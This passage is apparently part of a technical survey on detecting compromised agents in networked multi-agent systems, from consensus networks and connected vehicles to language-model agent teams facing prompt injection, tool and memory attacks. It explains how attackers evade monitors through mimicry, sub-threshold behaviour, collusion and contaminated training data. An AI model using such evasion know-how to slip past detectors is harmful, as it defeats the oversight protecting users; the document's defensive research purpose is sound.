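| What an honest agent must do | Connectivity required |
|---|---|
| Detect that up to k agents are misbehaving | k + 1 |
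| Identify k faulty agents | k + 1 |
| Identify k malicious agents | 2k + 1 |

The positive results hold for almost all choices of the averaging weights. The first row holds because k colluding agents who separate an observer from the rest of the network control everything it receives from the other side, and can send it a consistent false account. To identify them, the observer also has to rule out other sets of k agents as the culprits. If 2k agents separate the observer from the rest of the network, and half of them contradict the other half, the observer may be unable to tell which half is lying.

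Collusion matters here, as it did for the hotels. When the starting values are known, a single intruder's interference always affects what every observing agent sees. But Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a network in which two intruders make equal and opposite changes that cancel out before reaching a particular observer.

The travel team falls far short of these requirements. The checker gets information about the web reader's work only through the planner, so a compromised planner could hide any change it made. A direct link from the reader to the checker would expose a discrepancy, but with only two conflicting reports, the checker still couldn't tell which agent had altered the account number.

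Even with enough links, exact identification requires each agent to know the whole network and run a number of filters proportional to the number of ways to choose k suspects from the other agents. For three suspects, growing the network from 21 agents to 101 multiplies the number of filters by about 140.

### Agreement without a detector

An alternative is to limit a bad agent's influence without identifying it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a rule that needs no detector and no map of the network. Each agent assumes that at most F of its neighbours are compromised, where F is now a number of agents. It discards the F largest of its neighbours' values above its own and the F smallest of those below. If there are fewer than F values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. Then it averages the rest with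 its own value.

Take five agents that all communicate with one another and want to agree on a fair nightly price in euros. Four are honest and start at 100, 102, 104 and 106. The fifth always reports 500, and F is 1.

| Honest agent's value | Discards | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 100, 102, 104, 106 | 103 |
| 102 | 100 and 500 | 102, 104, 106 | 104 |
| 104 | 100 and 500 | 102, 104, 106 | 104 |
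| 106 | 100 and 500 | 102, 104, 106 | 104 |

In the next round the first agent moves to €103.75, and the group settles at €104. With plain averaging, the honest agents would all have moved to €182.40 in the first round and eventually to €500. The rule guarantees that honest agents stay within the range of their own starting values, here €100 to €106, but it doesn't recover the exact honest average, which was €103. An attacker who reports €106 can still push the result up slightly, but not above €106.

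*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes a well-connected network that never reaches agreement under this rule, even though every agent is honest. A network of this kind could have two groups of five agents, with each agent linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. Its connectivity is 5, enough to identify two malicious agents in the averaging networks above. But if one group starts at 100 and the other at 110, each agent discards its partner's value as an extreme, and neither group's values ever change.

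Robustness prevents this. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its group. The rule succeeds whenever the network is (2F + 1)-robust, every honest agent has at most F compromised neighbours, and each compromised agent sends the same value to everyone. The five fully linked agents are 3-robust, which is just enough for F = 1, while the network of two groups of five is only 1-robust.

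Ignoring outliers protects a team from a lone liar, but the rule can also hurt users by discarding correct information that only one agent has. If only one honest agent knew that the hotel had doubled its price, the others would discard its value as an extreme.

### Mimicry, and what it costs the attacker

The undetectable attacks above depend on exact knowledge of a physical system. For a similar problem in software, Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry attacks on host-based intrusion detection systems*, introduced the term "mimicry attack", meaning an intrusion disguised to avoid detection, and demonstrated one against a working anomaly detector. Mimicry is possible because a detector's description of normal behaviour covers only what it measures. For example, a detector that checks the order of a program's requests but not their contents cannot distinguish two runs that differ only in which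 file the program opens. In the travel team, the sequence of reading, planning, paying and checking is the same whether the account being paid belongs to the hotel or to a thief. Detectors that also examine contents leave less room for mimicry, but they must learn a wider range of normal behaviour.

The best reply to this is that imitating normal behaviour restricts what the attacker can do. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who knows the detector's model and threshold and always stays below that threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition, so the paper instead measures how much damage the attacker could do per unit of time and compares it with the average time between false alarms.

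They tested this in a room-sized water treatment plant, where water with a pH below 5 would damage filters and pipes. A simple model of the plant had caught every attack in an initial round of tests. They also tested three models, all more complex than the first, against attacks designed to evade detection. The most detailed kept the pH above 5 for more than five minutes, and the other two for less than three. None could prevent the damage indefinitely, but they gained time for another safeguard to act.

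Detectors with memory limited the damage better. In a test on a water tank, a detector that judged each reading separately let undetected attacks spill large amounts of water unless its threshold was so low that it raised many false alarms. A CUSUM detector prevented a spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. That is because a CUSUM detector limits the total as well as each score. In the earlier numerical examples, an attacker facing a threshold of 3 on each score can keep every score just under 3, for a total of nearly 300 over 100 steps. The CUSUM detector subtracts 0.5 from each score and raises an alarm when the running total reaches 4, so undetected scores can total at most 54 over the same period.

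This reply works for harm that builds up gradually, such as a booking agent that overcharges every customer by a few euros. It is weaker for a single irreversible act. Urbina and colleagues note that attacks on information systems mostly either succeed or fail, whereas an attacker can vary the damage to a physical process continuously. A thief who must request an ordinary deposit gets €600 instead of €6,000, but the user still loses €600. A leaked password is just as useful to the thief if the message containing it looks ordinary.

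### Harm in the data that define normal

So far P has described genuinely normal behaviour, but a detector has to estimate P from past runs, and some of those may have been harmful. Suppose a share ε of the training runs came from the attack the detector should catch. The detector then learns

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εQ

as its picture of normal. Since P′ is never smaller than εQ, the likelihood ratio Q / P′ can never exceed 1/ε. If 5% of past runs were harmful, the detector's ratio never exceeds 20, even for a record that no honest run could produce.

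In the earlier examples, asking the user to confirm a payment required a ratio of about 5, and interrupting a search query required about 200. The contaminated detector could still raise alarms about payments, but never about search queries. If an agent was compromised before anyone began recording it, and all its training runs were harmful, P′ equals Q and the detector treats the attack as normal behaviour.

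Consensus networks have a similar weakness. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that an agent can lie about its starting value and then follow the rules perfectly. If the false value is plausible, nothing in the later exchange reveals it. The damage is limited. If five agents weight one another equally and one overstates its value by 50, the final result is 10 too high. Honest agents can reject some lies if they know in advance which starting values are acceptable.

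### Which results apply to language-model agents

The total variation bound applies to language-model agents without change, because it assumes nothing about the agents or the detector. But it is hard to calculate, because nobody knows the distribution of all the messages a team might normally write, and Q changes whenever attackers change their methods. Steps also aren't independent, and one injected instruction can alter behaviour abruptly instead of adding 0.0005 nats at a time. How closely real attackers can imitate normal messages therefore has to be measured by experiment. Tests with adaptive attackers are described under "Experiments with detectors that read agents' messages".

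The control-theory conditions don't provide guarantees here, because they require linear equations that the monitor knows, and no such equations describe how a planner responds to a web page. The undetectability argument still holds in a more general form: if an honest run could have produced the same record as an attack, no monitor of that record can identify the attack. Counting separate paths can still help find a weak point in a message graph, such as a planner that relays everything.

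Resilient consensus can apply directly when agents exchange numbers, such as prices or ratings, but free text has no largest or smallest value to discard. The limit on compromised agents is a more serious problem, because agents in a team often use the same underlying model and read the same pages, so one injection may compromise several at once. If two of the five agents in the price example reported 500, each honest agent would discard only one of those reports, and the group would drift to 500.

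False data is also easier to detect in physical systems than in most teams of software agents. Water levels must follow the inflow and outflow, so a false reading eventually conflicts with another measurement. A team of agents can detect a false account number only if it has an independent source to compare it with. Confirming accounts through a separate channel would provide one, much as the trustworthy generator reading did for the power grid.

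## Simulations of vehicles, robot swarms and trained teams

In physical systems, a detector can check agents' reports against the physical world, but a single check is often wrong. A car's sensor can misjudge a distance in heavy rain, and a compromised car can send mostly true reports. Designers of vehicle networks and robot swarms therefore record the alarms each agent triggers and use that record to decide whether to keep accepting its reports. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from simulations.

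### Trust scores

Han, Krummacker and colleagues (2022), in *Trust-Awareness to Secure Swarm Intelligence from Data Injection Attack*, simulated 100 robots looking for a target in a field 60 metres square. Each robot knows its own position and takes a noisy measurement of its distance from the target. The robots share their positions and measurements, and each steers partly towards the spot where it got its own shortest measurement and partly towards the spot where any robot has reported the shortest one. Without attackers, the robots end up about 5 metres from the target on average.

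In the attacks, 3 to 10 of the robots sometimes sent false reports. Reporting a distance of zero was especially damaging, because no true measurement can be lower, so that robot's position stays recorded as the best. Sending false reports in one round out of ten was enough to mislead the swarm.

Han and colleagues didn't build a detector. They assumed one that misses half of all false reports and raises an alarm on 5% of true ones, and asked what a record of its alarms could add. Each robot has a trust score ρ that starts at 0.5. Of the update rules they compared, this one worked best:

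ρ becomes min(ρ + 0.05, 1) after a report without an alarm, and ρ / 2 after an alarm.

The swarm treats a robot as an attacker while its score is below 0.382.

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Trust score | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.213 |
| Swarm listens | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |

A robot with a perfect score of 1 can survive one alarm, which takes it to 0.5, but not two in a row.

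By a rough calculation, this rule can catch robots that lie often but miss those that lie only occasionally. A robot that lies in half its reports sets off an alarm on 27.5% of them (half of its lies, plus 5% of its true reports). It therefore sends about 2.6 reports between alarms, and its score recovers by only 0.13. If the alarms came at even intervals, its score would move between about 0.13 and 0.26, well below the threshold. A robot that lies in one report out of ten sets off an alarm on 9.5% of them, and its score would move between about 0.48 and 0.95, so the swarm would go on listening to it.

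The simulation results agree. When attackers lied half the time, the rule caught more of them than the raw alarms did. When they lied a tenth of the time, no rule did better than the raw alarms, and the swarm missed more than 85% of attackers. Trust scores did reduce false alarms within about ten rounds. Raising the threshold would catch more of the occasional liars but would also exclude more honest robots.

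Graded trust worked better than a strict cut-off against robots that occasionally send false reports. In the best version, the swarm picks reports at random in each round, favouring those from trusted robots. It also deletes the best record if the robot that supplied it later loses trust.

The study's weak point is that its imaginary detector makes errors independently from one round to the next. A real detector probably misses the same kind of lie every time. A robot that told only lies of that kind would set off no more alarms than an honest robot, so its history would not show that it was lying.

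### Opinions with room for ignorance

A trust score of 0.5 could belong to a newcomer or to an agent with a long and mixed record. Subjective logic, an extension of probability theory, keeps the two apart by splitting an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. Müller, Meuser and colleagues (2019), in *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems*, applied it to connected vehicles. For a yes-or-no question, with r observations in favour and s against,

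b = r / (r + s + 2),  d = s / (r + s + 2),  u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

To get a single probability, the method shares out the uncertainty according to the prior probability a:

P = b + a·u.

Suppose three cars report ice on a bridge and a fourth denies it. Each car has made eight observations that agree with one another, the prior is 0.5, and the network trusts all four cars equally.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | P(ice) |
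|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three reporting cars | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| The car that denies it | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All observations added together | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

Adding the observations together makes sense if all four cars are honest and their observations are independent. But if one of them is lying or has a broken sensor, its report should not count. Müller and colleagues therefore measure the conflict between each pair of cars first. For a yes-or-no question this comes to

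conflict = |P₁ − P₂| × (1 − u₁) × (1 − u₂).

Two reporting cars have a conflict of 0. A reporting car and the denying car have a conflict of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, far above the range of 0.15 to 0.2 that Müller and colleagues found reasonable for the threshold. The method sorts the cars into groups that agree, takes the average opinion of the largest group as the truth, and classifies any car that conflicts with it as misbehaving, in this case the fourth car. A broker, the server that relays all messages, reduces the belief value for that car's reliability by 51%, for example from 0.90 to 0.44. In severe cases it revokes the car's certificate, so the car can no longer take part.

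The method needs most of the agents near an event to be honest. Because the broker knows every car's real identity, one attacker can't pose as three cars. The broker may also use hidden observers, which are trusted agents that measure the road and listen without sending anything, so attackers never know who could contradict them.

In a simulated junction, two cars colluded to discredit a roadside sensor, and the only other witness was a car that saw the scene briefly. The method detected the collusion about 70% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 6% to 12% of cases, depending on the threshold. Müller and colleagues also simulated the traffic of Cologne, with 10% of agents misbehaving. At one setting, a check flagged about 45% of misbehaving agents' reports and 10% of honest ones. They estimated that if the network excluded any agent with all three reports in a batch flagged, it would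 exclude 76.1% of misbehaving agents and 1.49% of honest ones after 15 batches.

That estimate rises over a longer period. Each batch has a 0.1³, or one in a thousand, chance of excluding a given honest agent. By the same formula, the network would have excluded 14% of honest agents after 150 batches and 78% after 1,500, if it never readmitted any. The formula also assumes that an agent's three alarms are independent. A car with a slightly misaligned sensor would fail all three checks for the same reason, so the network would exclude it much sooner.

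### False messages between vehicles

Connected cars broadcast their position, speed and heading, often with a digital signature. As *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) explains, a signature confirms who sent a message but not that its content is true, so a compromised car with valid credentials passes every cryptographic check. Misbehaviour detection looks for false content, such as reported positions that don't fit the car's reported speed.

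Researchers had little basis for comparing such detectors until van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) published *VeReMi*, a set of simulated message logs that anyone could reproduce and extend. The first release had five attacks, all on position data. A 2020 extension added sensor errors and attacks on other data, such as speed. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) moved the simulation to the city of Ingolstadt and added cautious and aggressive drivers. It has 15 attacks, and detectors are trained on data from one part of the city and tested on data from another. According to VeReMi's *Datasets*, the NextGen attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 release.

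The share of attackers in these logs is very high, at 20% in the newest release, and *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) reports 30% for the version it used. If a detector has 98% precision and a 98% detection rate when 30% of messages are false, its precision would be only about 10% if one message in a thousand were false.

Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, tested how well attacks can be detected when some data is missing, as often happens when buildings or lorries block the radio signal. Their detector learns by trial and error, with a larger penalty for a missed attack than for a false alarm, and it uses earlier messages and its own earlier decisions. They compared it with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.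 The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1, for complete data and for data with 20% of values missing at random.

| What the attacking car sends | New detector, complete | New detector, 20% missing | XGBoost, complete | XGBoost, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same position every time | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Its position with a fixed error | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
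| Random positions | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speeds | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| True data, but late | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The new detector was better on complete data in every row, but it lost its lead in two of them when data were missing. Sedar and Kalalas then simulated an attacker who fills the gaps with plausible values, knowing only the averages and usual spread of the data. In the random-speed test, this attacker evaded the new detector in 58% to 78% of attempts, although overall accuracy stayed around 90%. The attacker evaded XGBoost in under 1% to 35% of attempts. An operator who chose a detector by its score on complete data would therefore have picked the one this attacker evaded more often.

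Logs also can't show how a false message affects traffic, because the cars in them never react to it. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which cars do react. In each run, 374 of 1,870 vehicles were attackers, and 150 others adjusted their speed according to the messages they received. False reports of speed and motion raised the number of collisions in an hour from 66 to 105. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second, and the car behind it sped up to follow and hit it two seconds later.

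Harm could also spread through true messages. A stationary attacker claimed to be accelerating, and the car that received this message began to move. That car truthfully reported its own movement, and a third car started moving in response. A detector that examined only the messages the third car acted on would have found nothing false.

Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds and didn't test a detector. Four of the nine groups of attacks produced slightly fewer collisions than normal traffic, so a difference of five or ten collisions may be chance, though the increase of 39 is less likely to be.

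### Teams that predict one another

Some teams have no physical law or written rule to check an action against, because the agents learned how to behave by trial and error. This is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents practise a task together and adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the team itself as the model of normal behaviour. After the team has finished training, each agent trains a neural network to predict every teammate's next action from what the agent itself can observe. At each step it computes

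ln (p(a) / p_max),

where p(a) is the predicted probability of the action the teammate took, and p_max that of the most likely action. The normality score is the average over recent steps, and the agent raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold.

Suppose a teammate first takes the most likely action, which scores 0. Its second action has a probability of 30% when the most likely action has 60%, which scores −0.69. Its third has 2% when the most likely has 80%, which scores −3.69. The average is −1.46, which would trigger an alarm if the threshold were −1. Dividing by p_max prevents false alarms when several actions are similarly likely. If five actions are equally likely, each has a probability of only 20%, but all score 0.

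Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on a chase, a food-gathering task and two battles in the video game StarCraft II. In each, an attacker controlled one agent, either by choosing its actions directly or by falsifying what it observed. The table gives the AUROC.

| Task | Attacker chooses actions | Attacker falsifies observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 5 agents | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II, 10 agents | 1 | 0.999 |
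| Chase, 3 hunters | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Food gathering, 5 agents | 0.979 | 0.873 |

These figures count whole games, so they account for the many checks within each game. In the larger battle, which can last 150 steps, the detector caught either attack in fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. It had less evidence in the chase, because the hunters have only five possible actions and at first almost any of them is plausible.

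The two attacks in the table ignore the detector. Kazari and colleagues also trained an attacker that had access to the detector's predictions and thresholds and was penalised during training for improbable actions. In the battles and the chase, this attacker could avoid detection only by behaving more like a loyal teammate, which reduced the damage it did. In food gathering, however, it did as much damage as an attacker that ignored the detector, and was caught in only about 20% of games. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents may observe too little in common to predict one another, or that the task may need such exact cooperation that a small deviation ruins it. Either explanation could apply to a team of software agents, where one wrong digit in an account number can ruin a task.

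*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the method to continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle. The network predicts a bell-shaped distribution over each teammate's possible actions instead of a probability for each action. Both versions learn normal behaviour from earlier runs, so a team that keeps learning after deployment would also need to retrain its detectors.

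### What simulations leave out

In a simulation, unlike on a real road, designers can replay the same hour of traffic with and without an attack, and they know exactly which agent sent false data. If an attacker who knows only averages can evade a detector on clean simulated data, there is little reason to trust that detector on a real road.

Success is harder to interpret, because the researchers choose the attackers. A detector that scores well on the 15 attacks in a dataset may not do as well on others. The score also depends on how the researchers define an attack. Hermann and colleagues label a message as an attack only if it deviates from the truth by more than a set amount, so a detector is not penalized for missing an attacker who stays below that threshold.

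The physics is simplified too. Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's check for a safe following distance whenever a car was acting on messages, which helps explain why there were 66 collisions in an hour without any attack. Real cars would also have cameras and radar, which could contradict a false message. None of these simulations includes users, so they can't show whether people would be hurt or delayed, or whether drivers would turn off the warnings after repeated false alarms.

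### The lone honest witness

Connected cars exchange messages mainly to warn each other of things they can't see themselves. These warnings are most valuable when no other car can confirm them, which is also when they look most like anomalies.

In the reverse of the icy bridge example, one car detects a child on the road behind a parked van, and three cars with a view of the rest of the street report that the road is clear. The numbers are the same as before, with a conflict of 0.512, so Müller and colleagues' method would classify the only correct car as misbehaving. An honest majority doesn't prevent this error, because all four cars are honest. When a user reports a conflict, the broker temporarily revokes the certificates of all agents involved before it decides who was right, so the warning could lapse while the child is still on the road.

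This need not be rare. If each of the other three cars had an independent 50% chance of missing the child, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. If they miss it because the same van blocks their views, that figure rises to 50%. Trained teams have a similar problem, since an agent's reaction to something its teammates can't observe will look improbable to them.

Subjective logic gives the witness some protection, provided the other cars report how little they saw. If each bases its denial on a single observation, its uncertainty is 0.67 and its conflict with the witness falls to 0.15, below a threshold of 0.2. With two observations each, the conflict is 0.26 and the witness again risks being flagged. A car whose view is blocked must therefore report that it couldn't see, not that it saw nothing.

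It also helps to decide separately whether to act on the warning and whether to exclude the car that sent it. If slowing down needlessly costs €1 in lost time and hitting someone costs at least €10,000, then by the cost rule for alarms, the other cars should slow down if there is even a 0.01% chance that the warning is true. Excluding the sender needs much stronger evidence, and it can wait until another car has passed the van and looked. Cars should still respond gently to an unconfirmed warning, because an attacker could send false warnings to make them brake hard. If exclusion were easy, attackers could also use it against honest cars, much as the two cars at the simulated junction tried to get an honest sensor discredited.

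## Experiments with detectors that read agents' messages

Teams of language-model agents often have no physical measurements to check reports against, so several detectors look for the agent whose messages fit the conversation worst and cut that agent off. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a detector on labelled attacks. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one on normal conversations plus artificial noise. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced XG-Guard, which adds evidence from single words. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang) looked for messages that a neural network fails to reconstruct.

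### One round, step by step

The agents work in rounds. In each round every agent writes a reply, and its neighbours in the message graph read it. The detector then runs before the next round:

1. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. The detector builds the message graph, with a vector for each agent and a link wherever one agent reads another.
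3. It computes an anomaly score for each agent.
4. It picks the suspects and cuts their links.
5. The agents answer again, using the question and the replies they can still read.

When an agent is suspect, G-Safeguard removes only the links through which the agent sends messages. BlindGuard and XG-Guard cut its links in both directions, and GUARDIAN deletes it from the team. These defenses add little to the time needed to run the agents. BlindGuard, for example, lengthened an average three-round run from about 32 seconds to 34.

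Cutting links limits the spread of an attack but can't undo what happened in the round when it began. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already been compromised by the time their detector identifies an attacker. That delay matters more when one message can trigger a bank transfer than when a team votes on an answer after three rounds.

### What counts as a successful attack

Miao et al. and Pan et al. reused Wang et al.'s test design, so their results are broadly comparable. In the prompt-injection tests, compromised agents try to persuade the others to give wrong answers to questions about common sense (the CSQA dataset), academic subjects (MMLU) or school mathematics (GSM8K). In the tool attacks, they pass on planted instructions to misuse tools, for example to steal data. In the memory attacks, they start with false information in their stored context. The agents are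 connected in a chain, a tree, a star with one central agent, or a random network.

The main measure is the share of agents whose output is malicious or incorrect after three rounds. All three papers call it the attack success rate, but it counts agents instead of attacks and includes mistakes not caused by an attack. In one test, 29% of GPT-4o-mini agents answered the common-sense questions incorrectly before they had read one another's replies, so a detector of compromised agents could not be expected to bring the rate to zero.

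### Learning from labelled attacks

G-Safeguard is a supervised graph neural network. It gives each agent a vector summarising everything the agent has written, and each link a vector summarising the messages sent along it. The network then updates each agent's vector by combining it with the vectors of the agents whose messages that agent reads and of the links between them. After two updates, an agent's vector reflects agents up to two links away. A final step converts the vector into a probability p that the agent is compromised.

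The network assigns each agent a probability p of being compromised. The penalty is −ln p for each compromised agent and −ln(1 − p) for each honest one. For a compromised agent, the penalty is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

Wang and colleagues trained their detector on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents and then tested it on teams built on five models. The table gives the share of bad outputs in the star network.

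| Model | MMLU, before any exchange | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, G-Safeguard | Tool attack, undefended | Tool attack, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 21% | 8% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 43% | 20% | 71% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 43% | 20% | 17% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 46% | 7% | 68% | 25% |

On the MMLU questions, the detector kept every team's performance close to its starting level, even though four of the five models had contributed nothing to its training data. Results against tool attacks were less consistent. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the defence worsened results in all four network shapes, by 3 to 8 percentage points. The detector may have cut off agents that would have steadied the others, or it may simply have failed to find the attackers, and the experiment doesn't show which.

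The detector also worked on teams larger than those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it on teams of eight agents, then applied it to teams of 20 to 80. After three rounds, 23% to 51% of outputs were bad without the defence, compared with 0% to 12% with it.

### Learning from normal runs and noise

BlindGuard is a one-class detector, so it needs only normal conversations. To give the detector something to contrast them with, Miao and colleagues pick some honest agents at random and distort their vectors:

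x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε / ‖ε‖.

Here x is the vector of an honest reply, ‖x‖ is its length, ε is a vector of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and α is the strength of the noise, set to 0.8. Dividing ε by its length leaves only a random direction, so the distortion is always 80% as long as the original vector.

In two dimensions, let x = (3, 4), with length 5, and ε = (0.8, −0.6), with length 1. Then

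x̃ = (3, 4) + 0.8 × 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (6.2, 1.6).

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the usual measure of how closely they agree. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Between x and x̃ it is 0.78. This example is typical, because in hundreds of dimensions a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to x, as it is here. The cosine is then about 1/√(1 + α²), so almost every artificial attacker is at about the same angle to the honest reply it came from.

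BlindGuard's performance depends on the strength of the noise, α. In a random network answering the common-sense questions, its AUROC was 0.75 at α = 0.8. It fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, at α = 0.03, where the artificial attackers are almost identical to honest agents, and to 0.63 at α = 10, where the noise swamps the original text.

A small neural network then processes each agent's own vector together with the average of its neighbours' vectors and the average for the whole team. Training makes the resulting vectors z similar among honest agents and different between honest and distorted ones. In use, an agent's anomaly score is its average dissimilarity from the team of N agents:

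sᵢ = −(1/N) Σⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ).

In a hypothetical group of eight agents, the cosine is 0.9 between two honest agents or two compromised ones, 0.3 between an honest and a compromised agent, and 1 between an agent and itself. If three agents are compromised, an honest one scores −(1 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3) / 8 = −0.69, and a compromised one scores −(1 + 2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3) / 8 = −0.54.

| Compromised agents out of eight | Honest agent's score | Compromised agent's score |
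|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 | −0.39 |
| 3 | −0.69 | −0.54 |
| 4 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| 5 | −0.54 | −0.69 |

The detector can distinguish compromised agents only while they are few. With four compromised agents, their scores equal those of the honest agents, and with five, the detector would isolate the honest agents first. Honest agents that have been persuaded of the wrong answer also count towards the compromised side, so a detector of this kind has to act before the error has spread to half the team.

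How much training helps BlindGuard depends on the attack and the shape of the network. When Miao and colleagues applied the score to untrained text vectors, the AUROC against prompt injection on CSQA fell from 0.86 to 0.66 in the star network and from 0.80 to 0.68 in the chain, but rose slightly in the random network, from 0.75 to 0.78. Against memory attacks, training raised the AUROC by less than 0.05 in every network shape. Ordinary text similarity is apparently enough to detect much of what BlindGuard detects.

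### Adding single words

A harmful instruction may take up only a few words of an otherwise helpful reply, and a single vector for the whole reply can obscure it. XG-Guard therefore also computes a vector for every word or part of a word. For each conversation, it averages the agents' vectors into two "themes", one from whole replies and one from words, and scores each agent by its distance from both. It trains only on normal conversations, learning to match agents with the theme of their own conversation and separate them from the theme of another.

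The word scores are sensitive enough to cause a problem. An attacker's unusual words can pull the word theme towards the attack, so that the honest agents look like the outliers. Pan and colleagues correct for this by weighting the word scores. Let a be an agent's reply score and w its word score, both standardised, and let c be the covariance of the two across the team, which is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when they disagree. The final score is

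s = a + c·w.

Suppose four agents have these scores, and the fourth is compromised.

| Agent | Reply score a | Word score w | a + w | a + c·w, with c = −0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.88 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 2.63 |

Adding the scores would make all four agents look the same. The negative covariance reverses the word scores, so the fourth agent stands out. However, the formula always takes the direction from the reply scores. If those were wrong and the word scores were right, it would reverse the correct scores and reinforce the error.

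The weighting made a large difference. Against tool attacks in the tree, XG-Guard had an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.91 for a version that used only reply scores and 0.48 for one that simply averaged the two scores.

The word scores also serve as an explanation of each alarm. In case studies, XG-Guard highlighted phrases urging other agents to accept a claim and phrases asking for personal details. It also sometimes highlighted punctuation marks, because the embedding model mixes the meaning of nearby words into them. An operator can't judge from case studies how often the highlighted words will be the relevant ones.

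Pan and colleagues compared the three detectors on teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. The table shows their results, averaged over the four network shapes. Each cell for a detector gives the AUROC, followed by the share of bad outputs after three rounds.

| Attack | Undefended | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 40% | 1.00, 19% | 0.78, 24% | 0.90, 23% |
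| Prompt injection, MMLU | 37% | 0.99, 18% | 0.83, 22% | 0.93, 21% |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 15% | 0.99, 8% | 0.67, 12% | 0.98, 10% |
| Tool attack | 41% | 0.99, 7% | 0.86, 15% | 0.99, 7% |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 22% | 0.99, 5% | 0.81, 11% | 0.99, 4% |
| Memory attack, CSQA | 25% | 0.96, 5% | 0.74, 14% | 0.94, 2% |

G-Safeguard has the advantage of labelled attacks, and Pan and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. XG-Guard performs almost as well without labels. It scored 0.87 on CSQA in the chain and just under 0.90 in the tree, so Pan and colleagues slightly overstate its results when they say it exceeds 0.90 in every setting.

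A detector that ranks suspects more accurately does not always protect the team better. On MMLU questions in the tree network, XG-Guard's AUROC was 0.92 and BlindGuard's 0.81, yet 21% of outputs were bad with XG-Guard and 18% with BlindGuard. Teams also need a more effective detector when their models are more easily swayed by their peers. When Miao and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B in a random network, 75% of outputs on CSQA were bad without a defence. BlindGuard reduced this to 46%, and G-Safeguard to 21%.

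### Reconstructing the conversation

GUARDIAN represents each agent in each round as a separate point in a graph and links each round to the next, so it can follow an error over time. A graph network compresses each round's vectors, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, combines the rounds. Two more networks then try to reconstruct the agents' latest text vectors and the links between agents. An agent that fits the pattern is easy to reconstruct, so GUARDIAN treats a large reconstruction error as an anomaly.

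For instance, if an agent's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and its reconstruction is (0.5, 0.9), the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. An agent with vector (0.9, −0.4) and reconstruction (0.6, 0.5) has a squared error of 0.3² + 0.9² = 0.90. During training, GUARDIAN balances errors in the text against errors in the links, and a penalty forces it to discard unhelpful detail. After each round, it removes the agent with the highest score.

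Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about 35 marbles whose answer is 8. Four agents disagreed in the first round, and GUARDIAN removed one, which was malicious. The other three still disagreed, so GUARDIAN removed a second, which had mistakenly answered 6. The last two agreed on 8. GUARDIAN isn't meant to distinguish malice from error here, since either could mislead the user.

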